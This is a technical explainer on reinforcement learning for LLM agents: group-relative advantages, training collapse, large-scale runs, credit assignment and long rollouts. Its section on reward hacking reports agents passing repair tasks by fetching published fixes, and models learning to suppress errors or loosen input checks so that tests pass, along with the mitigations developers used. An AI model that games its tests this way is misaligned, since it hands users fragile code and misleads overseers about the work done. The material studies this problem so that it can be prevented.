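Suppose the model makes four attempts to repair auth.ts, and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The four advantages add up to zero.

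Suppose the successful attempt read the test file and the other three guessed what the tests required, and that the model had been reading the file 25% of the time. If the choice depends on just two adjustable numbers, one for each option, a step of size 0.1 along the average gradient raises the probability of reading the file to about 26.7%. A single update changes little, so training relies on the same preference being right across many tasks.

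GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout. If a successful attempt also opened ten irrelevant files, the update reinforces that too. This unwanted reinforcement has to average out over many groups, unless developers use a finer method of credit assignment.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same is true if all four succeed. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$:

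| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups, 4 rollouts | Useful groups, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The most useful tasks are those the model solves on some attempts but not others. Making more attempts per task helps with harder tasks, but at a success rate of 0.1%, even a group of 16 will nearly always contain only failures, which give the model nothing to learn from. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes running the model on every task before RL and removing those that were too easy or too hard. This filtering has to continue during training, because an improving model will start to solve some tasks every time. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trained a planner for robots with six attempts per starting situation, took no training samples from groups in which every attempt received the same reward.

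GRPO inherits much of its machinery from an older method, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). Rollouts are expensive, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. PPO tracks this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises

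$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, training stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, training stops pushing the probability down once it reaches 0.08. This prevents a few lucky rollouts from changing the model drastically.

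The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward from any point in a rollout, so each token can have a different advantage. GRPO has no critic, which saves the memory and computation one would use, but it needs several attempts at every task.

### What comes before RL

RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, so developers first spend a great deal of effort on getting it there. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026), in *MiMo-V2.6*, describe the whole sequence for two models, Pro and the smaller Flash, that the Chinese electronics company released with open weights:

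1. *Pretraining* is the next-token prediction that produces a base model, here on 30 trillion tokens for Pro and 48 trillion for Flash. It supplies general knowledge, including knowledge of programming languages and of how software usually fits together.
2. *Mid-training* continues the prediction on a mixture that includes many transcripts of agents at work. These transcripts contain much of the process that finished documents leave out. The team also extended the context window to a million tokens at this stage. Its stated purpose was to widen the range of approaches the model might try during RL.
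3. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate good responses and rollouts. It is short here, and mostly a way to make the model's behaviour regular enough for RL, for instance in how it writes tool requests.
4. RL in environments then trains the model on its own attempts.

Imitation and RL are more similar than they look. One common way to get good rollouts for imitation is to let a model attempt each task several times and keep only the successes. Training the model to imitate its own successes amounts to a policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. In the auth.ts example, this method would use only the first rollout, whereas GRPO would also push the model away from what it did in the other three.

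Hu, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) that fixed training examples are often not enough to teach a model to explore and recover from errors. Ross had the same problem with his racing game.

Xiaomi's figures show roughly how much each part of training adds. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Pro scored 58.4 at the start of RL and 72.6 at the end, while Flash went from 48.7 to 65.7. The earlier stages had already produced a capable agent, and RL added 14 to 17 points. The split isn't clean, since models that had themselves gone through RL may have produced some of the transcripts used in mid-training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order for a programming model from the company Cursor, which started with a strong general model, continued its pretraining, and then applied RL. The report's main lesson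 was to keep the training tasks close to the work the model would later do.

After RL, Xiaomi's team added a *distillation* stage, in which specialised teacher models guide a single student token by token. They used it partly for work they found hard to score automatically, such as doing scientific research and developing long games.

### LOOP: training in a simulated set of apps

Chen and colleagues provide one of the clearer tests of what RL adds, because they compare several agents in one environment, AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications and their users' data. The agent writes Python code, runs it, reads the result and continues, often for dozens of turns. At the end, tests hidden from the agent check whether the data in the apps has changed in the right way.

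The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on only 72 tasks from 24 scenarios, with six attempts per task. The reward for each attempt was the share of tests it passed. This helps when every attempt in a group fails, because an attempt that passes six of eight tests still scores higher than one that passes three.

Their method, LOOP, is a version of PPO without a critic. It compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, leaving out the rollout itself. For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of $1 - 0 = 1$, and each failure gets $0 - 1/3 \approx -0.33$. LOOP keeps only one copy of the language model in memory. The results on the standard test set were:

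| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The 32-billion-parameter model before RL | 39.2% |
| The same model trained with GRPO | 58.0% |
| OpenAI's o1, without training in AppWorld | 61.9% |
| The same 32-billion-parameter model trained with LOOP | 71.3% |

It is striking that training on 72 tasks nearly doubled the success rate. After training, the agent consulted the apps' documentation more, made fewer unwarranted assumptions, invented fewer facts and recovered better from setbacks. BabyAGI had invented facts too, such as temperatures in 2023, but here training made such inventions less frequent without a scaffold rule forbidding them.

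LOOP's model was trained in AppWorld, while o1 is a general model that had never practised there. The comparison therefore shows that a fairly small model can outperform a much larger one in a setting where it has trained, but not that it is a better agent in general. The 13-point gap between LOOP and GRPO also suggests that details of the update matter a good deal, at least with so few tasks.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also uses AppWorld, training a small open model with a reward for the final outcome only. It reports the best result among the trained agents it compares. It also identifies a shortage of tasks in an environment as a problem, because the model must then practise on the same ones many times.

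### RAGEN: training that collapsed

Wang and colleagues studied what can go wrong. They trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments:

- **Bandit:** The model chooses once between two options with names like Teacher and Engineer. One pays more on average but is riskier.
- **Sokoban:** The model pushes boxes onto targets. A box in a corner can't come out again, so some mistakes are final.
- **Frozen Lake:** The model has to cross a grid of ice, where it sometimes slips in a direction it didn't choose.
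- **WebShop:** This is the simulated shop from the ReAct experiments.

A model with half a billion parameters was trained on the first three tasks, and one with 3 billion was trained on WebShop. Each batch had eight starting situations with 16 rollouts each, and a rollout could last up to five turns. Training ran for 100 to 200 rounds, with GRPO or PPO.

Both methods worked well in WebShop, probably because the model was already fairly good at it. In Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose at first and then collapsed, though later with PPO than with GRPO. GRPO was steadier in Frozen Lake, where random slips make it hard for PPO's critic to predict the reward.

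In rollouts from early in the Bandit training, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the names might imply. Later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice each time. The researchers call this the *Echo Trap*. A phrase that happens to precede a reward becomes more likely, so it turns up in more of the next batch, and the model ends up training on near-copies of its own text. Once the rollouts in a group are all alike, they lack the differences GRPO learns from.

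There were some early signs of the collapse. With PPO in Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply at step 40, when performance was still near its best, and the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Spikes in the size of the gradient came last, and training rarely recovered after them.

Wang and colleagues made three changes that delayed or prevented this:

- They kept only the starting situations where rewards varied most between attempts. With PPO in Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% avoided the collapse entirely. They settled on 25% as their default.
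- They used a critic to smooth the estimates of the advantage.
- They loosened two restraints on the update. One was a penalty for moving away from the original model, which they removed. The other was PPO's upper limit, which they raised so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

Stable training didn't produce good reasoning, however. In Sokoban, the text the model wrote before acting shrank from an average of 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps. A version trained without this text did about as well on ordinary Sokoban, and better when the researchers changed the symbols (26% against 19%). The reward depended mostly on the result, so muddled reasoning followed by a lucky move earned as much as sound reasoning.

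These were tiny models playing games of a few turns, and even after training they solved only a fifth to a third of the Sokoban puzzles. Their reasoning got shorter, but that may not happen on harder tasks. MiMo's output grew longer during RL as its scores rose, even though Xiaomi's team penalised successful rollouts that were long for their group. The results probably differ because thinking helps a model repair a large program but hardly helps it push a box around a small grid.

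Large models have their own instabilities. MiMo is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of several hundred subnetworks, called experts. In one run, RL changed the router so much that the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. The team solved this by keeping the router fixed during RL.

### A full-scale run in 2026

In its main run, Xiaomi's team used 1,568 tasks per update with 16 rollouts each. That is about 25,000 rollouts per update, compared with 128 in RAGEN. Rollouts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. The published timeline covers 30 updates, or roughly 750,000 rollouts in total. The team puts the cost of RL at 2.6 million US dollars for Pro and 0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, generating the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

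Average rollout times differed by a factor of 66 between sources of tasks, so most of the hardware would sit idle if every update waited for the slowest rollout. The team therefore trains *asynchronously*. When a batch is full, the software pauses the unfinished rollouts, updates the model and lets the new version continue them, so one rollout can contain text from several versions of the model. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from another Chinese developer, also reports a move to asynchronous RL for long tasks.

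This conflicts with RAGEN's finding that models learned faster and generalised better when every update used fresh rollouts. Xiaomi accepted some stale rollouts for speed and limited the harm with the probability ratio $\rho$, initially ignoring any token whose probability had changed by more than a factor of five. Benchmark scores kept rising, so the compromise evidently worked, but only a run at that scale with entirely fresh rollouts would show how much the stale ones hurt learning.

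### Building and scoring environments

About 68% of the tasks in MiMo's RL were programming tasks, because tests can score them easily. To construct one, the team might start from a public record of a bug and the change that fixed it. They restore the program to its state before the fix and give the agent a description of the bug. If no adequate description exists, they have a language model write one from the fix and instruct it not to reveal the solution.

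Then they check the tests. Those that cover the bug must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the rest must pass both times. These results must hold over eight repetitions, which removes tests that fail at random. Next, an agent attempts the task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts and judges each one independently. The tests are probably incomplete if the second agent considers a passing solution wrong, and probably too strict if it considers a failing solution right.

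Other kinds of work need other ways of scoring:

| Task | What determines the reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing or extending a program | Tests | The tests miss a requirement or reject a valid solution |
| Office work with documents and databases | A list of yes-or-no criteria, some checked by code and some by a language model | The criteria are too loose or too strict, or the model's judgement varies |
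| Designing a website | A language model's ratings, and its comparison of several attempts at the same request | No fixed rule captures good taste |
| Reproducing a known security flaw | Whether the program crashes in the specified way and place | The agent causes a different crash |

Office tasks usually involve software that is unsafe or expensive to use in thousands of simultaneous rollouts. Xiaomi's team had agents build local programs that imitate the real software's operations and error messages. These programs run without a network, and the training software can reset them to the same starting point for each attempt.

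Some developers generate whole environments automatically. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) starts from mechanisms whose solutions are already available to the software and builds an interface around each. It produced 3,300 environments, 2,200 of them for training. An episode could last up to 1,000 turns, although half ended within 31. Such environments are plentiful and easy to score, but that doesn't show how far practice in them carries over to real work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Xiaomi model, describes running its programming agent through about 120,000 environments.

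The computers that run the environments also affect what the model learns. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) ran up to 280 attempts at once, each in its own small virtual machine with a 30-minute limit. An attempt that ran out of time scored zero, since the model was at least partly responsible. If the network failed, the developers excluded the attempt from training, because a zero would have taught the model to avoid whatever it was doing when the connection dropped.

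Another limitation of tests is that they treat all passing solutions alike. For some tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi's team multiplied the test result by a score for the quality of the solution and another for the way the agent worked. A passing attempt with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 then earns 0.4, and a failing one still earns zero. Because passing attempts can now earn different rewards, the model can still learn from a group in which every attempt passes.

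### Earning reward without doing the task

The policy gradient makes whatever behaviour preceded a high score more likely, whether or not the agent did the work the developers intended. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the score by exploiting the environment or the scoring. Tasks that involve repairing public software offer an obvious opportunity for this, because the solutions are already published.

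In one example from *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a popular testing tool. It reasoned that a later version might contain the fix, so it installed that version and read the source code. Other agents downloaded the corrected file or looked up the discussion where programmers had agreed on the solution. This is nearly useless as training, because the reward reinforces looking up answers when it was supposed to reinforce working out repairs. In ordinary use it would often be sensible, and a human programmer might well do the same.

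Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts try to solve the problem and fail, and the last one finds a leaked answer. Under GRPO's formula, the attempt that used the leaked answer gets an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16 when attempts either pass or fail. The other 15 each get −0.26. So a single loophole in an otherwise impossible task strongly reinforces cheating, whereas without the loophole the model would have learned nothing from the group.

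The team tried to close the loopholes before training. They removed later versions from the project's history, deleted leftover files that might reveal the solution and cut off network access. A separate agent then searched each environment for remaining ways to cheat and found many that the team had missed. The team fixed these and ran the search again, repeating the process until the agent could find no more.

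During training, a language model with access to the program examined groups of attempts and set the reward of any confirmed cheat to zero. If other attempts in the group had passed legitimately, the cheat got a negative advantage. If the cheat had been the only success, all rewards in the group became zero and the group no longer contributed to training, so the model being trained learned neither to cheat nor to avoid cheating.

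Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts, but that could still mean up to about 500 of the 25,000 rollouts in each update, and it includes only what the grader caught. The team also found a milder form of cheating that leaks don't explain. Without the extra grading, models trained to pass tests increasingly wrote code that suppressed error messages or relaxed input checks. The tests passed, but the programs became harder to maintain, and users would have had more trouble noticing when something broke.

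## How can one result at the end teach hundreds of decisions?

An agent working on a large program may make several hundred tool calls before the final tests run, and those tests may return only a single pass or fail. That result contains very little information, however long the rollout was, and it doesn't show which decisions produced it.

### At most one bit per rollout

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in its result, measured in bits, is

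$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This peaks at one bit when $p$ is 0.5. At a success rate of 5%, a success is surprising and carries 4.3 bits, but 19 results in 20 are failures that carry only 0.07 bits each, so the average is 0.29 bits.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits from a group of 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |

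The formula doesn't depend on the number of tokens. In next-token prediction, each token provides its own signal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token provides one bit at a probability of 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged roughly 130,000 tokens. At an average of one bit per token, a document of that length would provide 130,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail rollout of the same length provides at most one.

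The philosopher Toby Ord argues from this comparison that RL is a very inefficient way to train leading models. The model has to generate a whole attempt before it learns anything from it. Longer tasks need longer attempts, but the result still carries no more than one bit. An attempt ten times longer therefore gives a tenth of the information per token. On this argument, RL gets less efficient as developers move to the long tasks they most want models to do.

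But not all bits are equally useful. Much of what a model learns from predicting a document concerns wording and detail, such as whether the fox "jumps" or "leaps", and has no effect on whether a repair works. The single bit from a test records whether the repair worked. A base model may also have most of the necessary skills already, in which case training only has to change how often it uses them. In the LOOP experiment, practice on 72 tasks raised a model's score in AppWorld from 39% to 71%, which is hard to explain otherwise.

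Scale may make up for much of the rest. Xiaomi's main run used about 750,000 rollouts. If every reward had been pass or fail, the results would have carried at most 750,000 bits in total, or 94 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. (Some rewards were finer than pass or fail and could carry more than one bit, but a pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the success rate is exactly 50%, which is true of few tasks.) The larger model still gained 14 points on DeepSWE, at a cost of $2.6 million.

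Ord's arithmetic does show a limit on how much a model can learn from results alone. Nobody could teach a model a new programming language's whole library this way, 94 kilobytes at a time. The arithmetic also doesn't cover how the cost changes once a single rollout takes hours. But the one-bit limit applies only to the result, and a rollout contains much more information. Most proposed remedies use the rest of the rollout to work out which steps helped.

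### Credit from changes in the chance of success

If the training software could estimate the chance of success at every point in the auth.ts job, it could credit each step with the change that step made to the chance.

| Point in the rollout | Estimated chance of success | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.2 | – |
| After reading the test file | 0.5 | +0.3 |
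| After an edit that breaks another function | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| After a corrected edit that passes the tests | 1.0 | +0.7 |

The credits add up to 0.8, the total change from 0.2 to 1.0. GRPO, which compares only the final scores of several attempts, would have reinforced all three steps equally, including the bad edit. If the corrected edit had also failed and the rollout had ended at 0, the credits would have been +0.3, −0.2 and −0.3. Reading the test file would still have earned credit, even though the rollout failed.

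Using differences also removes an obvious way to cheat. If the software gave a reward of 0.3 for every relevant file the agent opened, an agent could increase its total by opening the same file ten times. Under the scheme in the table, opening the file again adds no reward because it doesn't change the chance of success.

One source of these estimates is a *value model*, another name for the critic that PPO trains to predict the reward. It applies what it learned from earlier rollouts to similar situations in new ones, without any extra information from the tests.

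Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply this to whole turns. With $V_t$ as the value model's estimate before turn $t$, the change over the turn is $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$, and on the last turn the actual reward takes the place of $V_{t+1}$. They then mix in the changes that came later:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the credits are those in the table. With $\lambda = 1$, each turn's credit is the final reward minus the estimate before that turn, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The bad edit now gets positive credit, but an error in one estimate distorts the credits less because the real result counts for more. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the credits are 0.375, 0.15 and 0.7. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore depends mostly on how far to trust the value model.

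Standard PPO applies the same rule to every token, so credit fades with the length of the text. With $\lambda = 0.99$, only 0.004% of a later change would reach a decision 1,000 tokens earlier. If credit faded once per turn instead, 92% would reach a decision eight turns earlier. In the search agent that Ren and colleagues examined, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the value model's estimates within a rollout, but those rollouts averaged only eight turns.

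A value model is least useful early in training, when there are few successes for it to learn from.

### Comparing rollouts that pass through the same state

*Group-in-group policy optimization* (GiGPO) assigns credit to single steps without a value model. It finds states that several rollouts of the same task reached and compares what the model did next in each rollout.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to heat an egg in ALFWorld, and in four of them it reaches a closed microwave while holding the egg. In two of those four it opens the microwave and later succeeds, and in the other two it walks away and fails. GiGPO raises the advantage of opening the microwave and lowers that of walking away. It adds these adjustments to the usual score for the whole attempt, and the comparison needs no extra attempts.

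*One Act, Many Masks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with each method. On ALFWorld, GRPO averaged 69.5% and GiGPO 90.1%. On WebShop, they averaged 62.8% and 73.8%. GRPO's ALFWorld results had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, so the exact gap there is uncertain, though large.

The same experiments revealed a problem that better credit assignment wouldn't fix. Two rollouts can reach the same state and issue the same command after differently worded reasoning. If one later succeeds and the other fails for unrelated reasons, ordinary RL raises the probability of one wording and lowers that of the other. Ma and colleagues average the probability changes across such responses without changing the credits. This raised GRPO's score on ALFWorld from 69.5% to 83.3%.

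GiGPO depends on different rollouts reaching the same state, which happens often in a simulated house with a few rooms. In web research, two agents that word their searches differently soon see different documents. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO, at 27.7% against 30.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 33.0% against 36.4% with a 30-billion-parameter one. The likely reason is a shortage of matching states, though the paper doesn't isolate its effect.

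If rollouts don't reach the same point by chance, the software can make them branch from one. In *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026), Du, Liu and colleagues let the model take a few steps, stop, and then continue several times from each point it reached. The share of continuations that succeed is a direct estimate of the chance of success from that point.

Suppose the model ends up at the sink and at the fridge equally often, and three of four continuations succeed from the sink but only one of four from the fridge. The estimated chances of success are 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5. The steps that led to the sink therefore get credit of +0.25, and those that led to the fridge get −0.25. The software then scores each continuation against the average of the others from the same place. The one success from the fridge gets $1 - 0 = +1$, because the other three failed, while each success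 from the sink gets $1 - 2/3 \approx +0.33$.

This would teach little if nearly every continuation failed, so training starts near the end of a known successful run, where only a step or two remains. Each time the model succeeds reliably, the starting point moves earlier, until the model can do the task from the beginning. In a second stage, the model branches from places it reached in its own attempts, so that it also practices from mistakes the successful run never made, as Ross's racing network had needed to do.

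### Judging the steps themselves

Developers can also score the intermediate steps directly. People can label each step as useful or not, a strong language model can judge the steps, or a *process reward model* can be trained to imitate such labels. These scores add information that the final result doesn't contain. But human labels are expensive for rollouts of hundreds of steps, and Tao and colleagues warn that a trained scorer's judgements may drift away from whether the final answer is correct. The policy gradient would then reinforce steps that the scorer rates highly, whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

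TRACE, which they proposed in July 2026, avoids a judge by using something the training software already has for research questions, namely the correct answer. It measures whether each tool call made that answer easier to predict:

1. The model being trained makes eight attempts at a question, with up to 60 tool calls each. It can search, open a document or find a phrase in one.
2. The software cuts each rollout after every tool result, which gives a series of ever longer transcripts.
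3. It appends the correct answer to each transcript and computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the answer's tokens. A frozen copy of the model from before training supplies the probabilities. It doesn't have to generate anything, so this is relatively cheap.
4. The remaining gap after $k$ tool calls is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$. The small constant keeps the gap above zero.
5. The credit for the next call is $\delta_k = \ln(d_k/d_{k+1})$. Halving the gap always earns $\ln 2$, or 0.69, whether it shrinks from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2.
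6. Each call also gets a discounted share of the credit for the two calls after it, and the last few calls get a share of the final result.
7. The software adds the turn's credit, multiplied by 0.2, to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole rollout.

An invented rollout with four tool calls gives these credits in step 5:

| Tool call | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 4.0 | – |
| A search that returns a list of links | 4.0 | 0 |
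| Opening the document with the key fact | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Repeating an earlier search | 2.0 | 0 |
| Opening a misleading document | 2.5 | −0.22 |

The first search earns nothing by itself because a list of links doesn't contain the fact, but the agent couldn't have opened the document without it. Step 6 corrects this by giving the search some of the credit from later calls. The software weights the three calls by 1, 0.8 and 0.64, so the search ends up with $(0.8 \times 0.69)/2.44 \approx 0.23$. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% without turn credit and 35.6% with a moderate look-ahead. With the longest look-ahead, it scored 28.9%, presumably because calls got credit for things they had little to do with.

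TRACE also helps when all eight attempts fail. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, but the turn credits remain. In the example, the first search still gets an advantage of about +0.045 and the misleading document about −0.045. Rollouts lengthened sooner under TRACE than under GRPO, perhaps because the model could get credit for searching further before it had learned to answer correctly.

On BrowseComp-Plus, training with TRACE raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 7.2% to 35.6%, and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4% to 42.6%. GRPO, which learns from the final result alone, reached 30.0% and 36.4%, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from the final result and one-fifth from better credit assignment. Across four benchmarks, three of them on the open web, TRACE's average lead over GRPO was 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger. The ablations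 were single training runs, so small differences between them are unreliable. TongyiDS, an agent of similar size with different data and training, scored 44.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, so better credit assignment alone didn't produce the best search agent.

The method's main limitation comes from step 3. A research question may have one short answer, such as a name or a date, but a bug has many good repairs. A frozen model might give the reference repair a low probability because the agent has found another way to fix the program. The prediction loss has the same weakness. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not work for long or open-ended outputs, and suggest that coding agents may need signals from running the code instead.

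### Two later methods

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper from October, has the agent identify which steps mattered. When its history gets too long, the agent writes a summary to continue from and must cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. If the rollout succeeds, the software increases the advantage of the cited turns.

An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the software checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same turn if they returned largely the same documents, a looser match than GiGPO's. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed attempt does, the turn gets a larger boost. If a failed attempt cites it too, it gets no boost. In failed attempts, the software increases the penalty for a turn if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt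 does.

Unlike TRACE, Self-Credit only multiplies an existing advantage. A useful search in a failed rollout therefore keeps its negative advantage, and the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. But Self-Credit doesn't need to measure the probability of a known answer, so it might transfer more easily to tasks with many good solutions. The paper tested it only on search and research questions.

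| Method | Model | Benchmark | Best baseline listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, Tao and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0% (GRPO) | 35.6% |
| TRACE, Tao and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 39.7% (GSPO, a relative of GRPO) | 42.6% |
| Self-Credit, Yin and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | 83 questions from BrowseComp-Plus | Strongest of several RL methods | 8.5 points higher |
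| Self-Credit, Yin and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | 83 questions from BrowseComp-Plus | Strongest of several RL methods | 5.6 points higher |
| Branching, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 86.7% (GiGPO) | 90.1% |
| Branching, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | WebShop | 65.0% (GiGPO) | 80.2% |

The table can't show which method is best. Self-Credit trained on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions and kept the other 83 for the test, whereas TRACE trained on artificial questions about a different collection of documents. With only 83 test questions, a lead of 8.5 points is about seven more correct answers.

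Du and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers. When Ma and colleagues trained the same small model with GiGPO, it reached 90.1% on ALFWorld, the same score as the branching method. On WebShop it reached 73.8%, which reduces the branching method's lead from 15 points to 6. The branching method also had successful example runs to start from, which GiGPO doesn't need.

These tasks all take tens of turns at most. TRACE allowed 60 tool calls in training and 80 in testing, and an ALFWorld task can take a little over 50 steps. These experiments don't show that the gains persist over hundreds of turns, where equal credit for every step should do the most harm.

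### When one rollout takes two hours

When a rollout involves hundreds of exchanges with the environment, the first problem is a practical one, that expensive hardware sits idle until the rollout finishes. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains on tasks of this length. The main one is NL2RepoBench, in which an agent builds a whole software project from a written description.

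With a Qwen model of 122 billion parameters, a rollout took 1.93 hours on average, and the slowest of each task's 16 rollouts took 2.96 hours on average. The rollouts in a group can't be compared until all 16 have scores, so 15 finished rollouts might wait an hour or more for the last one.

Developers usually either use all the processors for rollouts and then switch them all to training, or divide them permanently between the two jobs. In the first arrangement, most processors sit idle while the last few rollouts finish. Asynchronous systems use the second. In June 2025, *AReaL*, an open-source asynchronous system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, claimed a 2.77-fold speedup over synchronous training. But with rollouts this long, the training processors may wait far longer for a batch than they take to process it. Moving some of them to rollouts doesn't necessarily help. When the Alibaba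 team went from 16 machines for training and 16 for rollouts to 8 and 24, the first 12 updates took 27 hours instead of 25.

QwenGyre lets small groups of machines, which the paper calls cells, switch one at a time between serving rollouts and training. The 122-billion-parameter runs used eight cells, each able to serve 144 rollouts at once, for a total of 1,152. A cell can switch to training only if the cells still serving rollouts can handle all the unfinished ones and there are enough finished groups of rollouts to train on. If 1,000 rollouts are unfinished, seven cells have room for them (1,008 places), which frees the eighth. A second cell is freed only when the number falls to 864. A cell takes about 9 seconds to switch to training and 3 to switch back. With this method, the same 12 updates took 16 hours.

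Alibaba's rollouts had to keep running throughout, because its agents ran inside an unmodified copy of Claude Code, which the training system could not pause. Xiaomi's software, by contrast, could pause a rollout and continue it later. If a request to the model went unanswered, Alibaba's agent might time out and receive a low score that had nothing to do with the model's decisions. QwenGyre therefore redirects requests from a departing cell to one that is still serving rollouts.

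### Learning from an outdated model

By the time a two-hour rollout ends, training may have updated the model several times. The mistakes in the rollout are then those of an earlier version, and the current one may no longer make them. Wang and colleagues measure this *staleness* as the number of updates between the version that was current when the rollout joined the queue and the version about to learn from it. Its average is

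$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \varphi + \frac{\mu - 1}{2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of updates before the system sends new parameters to the machines that run rollouts, and $\varphi$ is the number of extra batches it keeps in the queue. If it collects enough rollouts for four updates and keeps no extra batches, the updates use data that is 0, 1, 2 and 3 versions old, an average of 1.5.

The formula shows why idle hardware and outdated data are hard to fix together. A longer queue keeps the processors busy, but each extra batch in it makes the data one model version older on average. The team compared the three arrangements at the same average staleness (1 and 1.5 updates) so that none could gain speed by using older data. To limit the harm from outdated data, they also limited the correction to a factor of five for tokens whose probability had changed.

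Alibaba's largest reported run trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model on 192 machines, with about 700,000 tokens per rollout. It completed 48 updates in 75 hours. Dividing the processors permanently would have taken 135 hours, and switching them all together would have taken 91. The share of NL2RepoBench tests passed rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Training scores were about the same under all three arrangements, so QwenGyre sped up learning without making the model learn more from each rollout.

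At 32 tasks per update and 16 rollouts per task, those 48 updates used 24,576 rollouts and roughly 17 billion tokens to gain six points. These figures illustrate Ord's concern, but they also show that a few tens of thousands of scores were enough to improve an already very capable model.

The scores were also finer than pass or fail. An agent that ran out of time could still earn a partial score for what it had built, so unfinished projects didn't all count as zero. If the scoring broke down and couldn't recover in time, the team excluded the rollout from training, because without a score they couldn't tell how well the agent had done.

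QwenGyre gives the same advantage to every part of a rollout that it selects for training, as in GRPO, without trying to work out which turns helped. It selects at most five stretches of text per rollout, favouring the main agent over any helpers, and counts shared text only once. The finer methods would be hard to add. TRACE needs a short correct answer, which a software project doesn't have. The branching method needs to restart a rollout from the middle, which Alibaba's setup can't do, and two agents that each write a project from scratch will rarely reach the same state. A value model has none of these restrictions, but it would have to learn to judge half-finished software from a few tens of thousands of scores.

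## How does an agent keep working when a task outgrows its context window?

In Alibaba's largest training run, a rollout averaged about 700,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, has a context window of 272,000 tokens, so a rollout of that length would fill it about two and a half times. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that researchers often conflate the number of steps a task takes, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, and whether information lasts from one step or session to the next. A scaffold can get a long task through a small window by summarising aggressively, at some risk to correctness. Even a very large window doesn't carry information between sessions if each one starts empty.

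### How quickly a window fills

Suppose a coding agent has a window of 272,000 tokens, and its standing instructions and the user's request take up 12,000. Each turn adds 2,600 tokens, mostly tool output. The window is full after

$$n = \frac{272{,}000 - 12{,}000}{2{,}600} = 100 \text{ turns}$$

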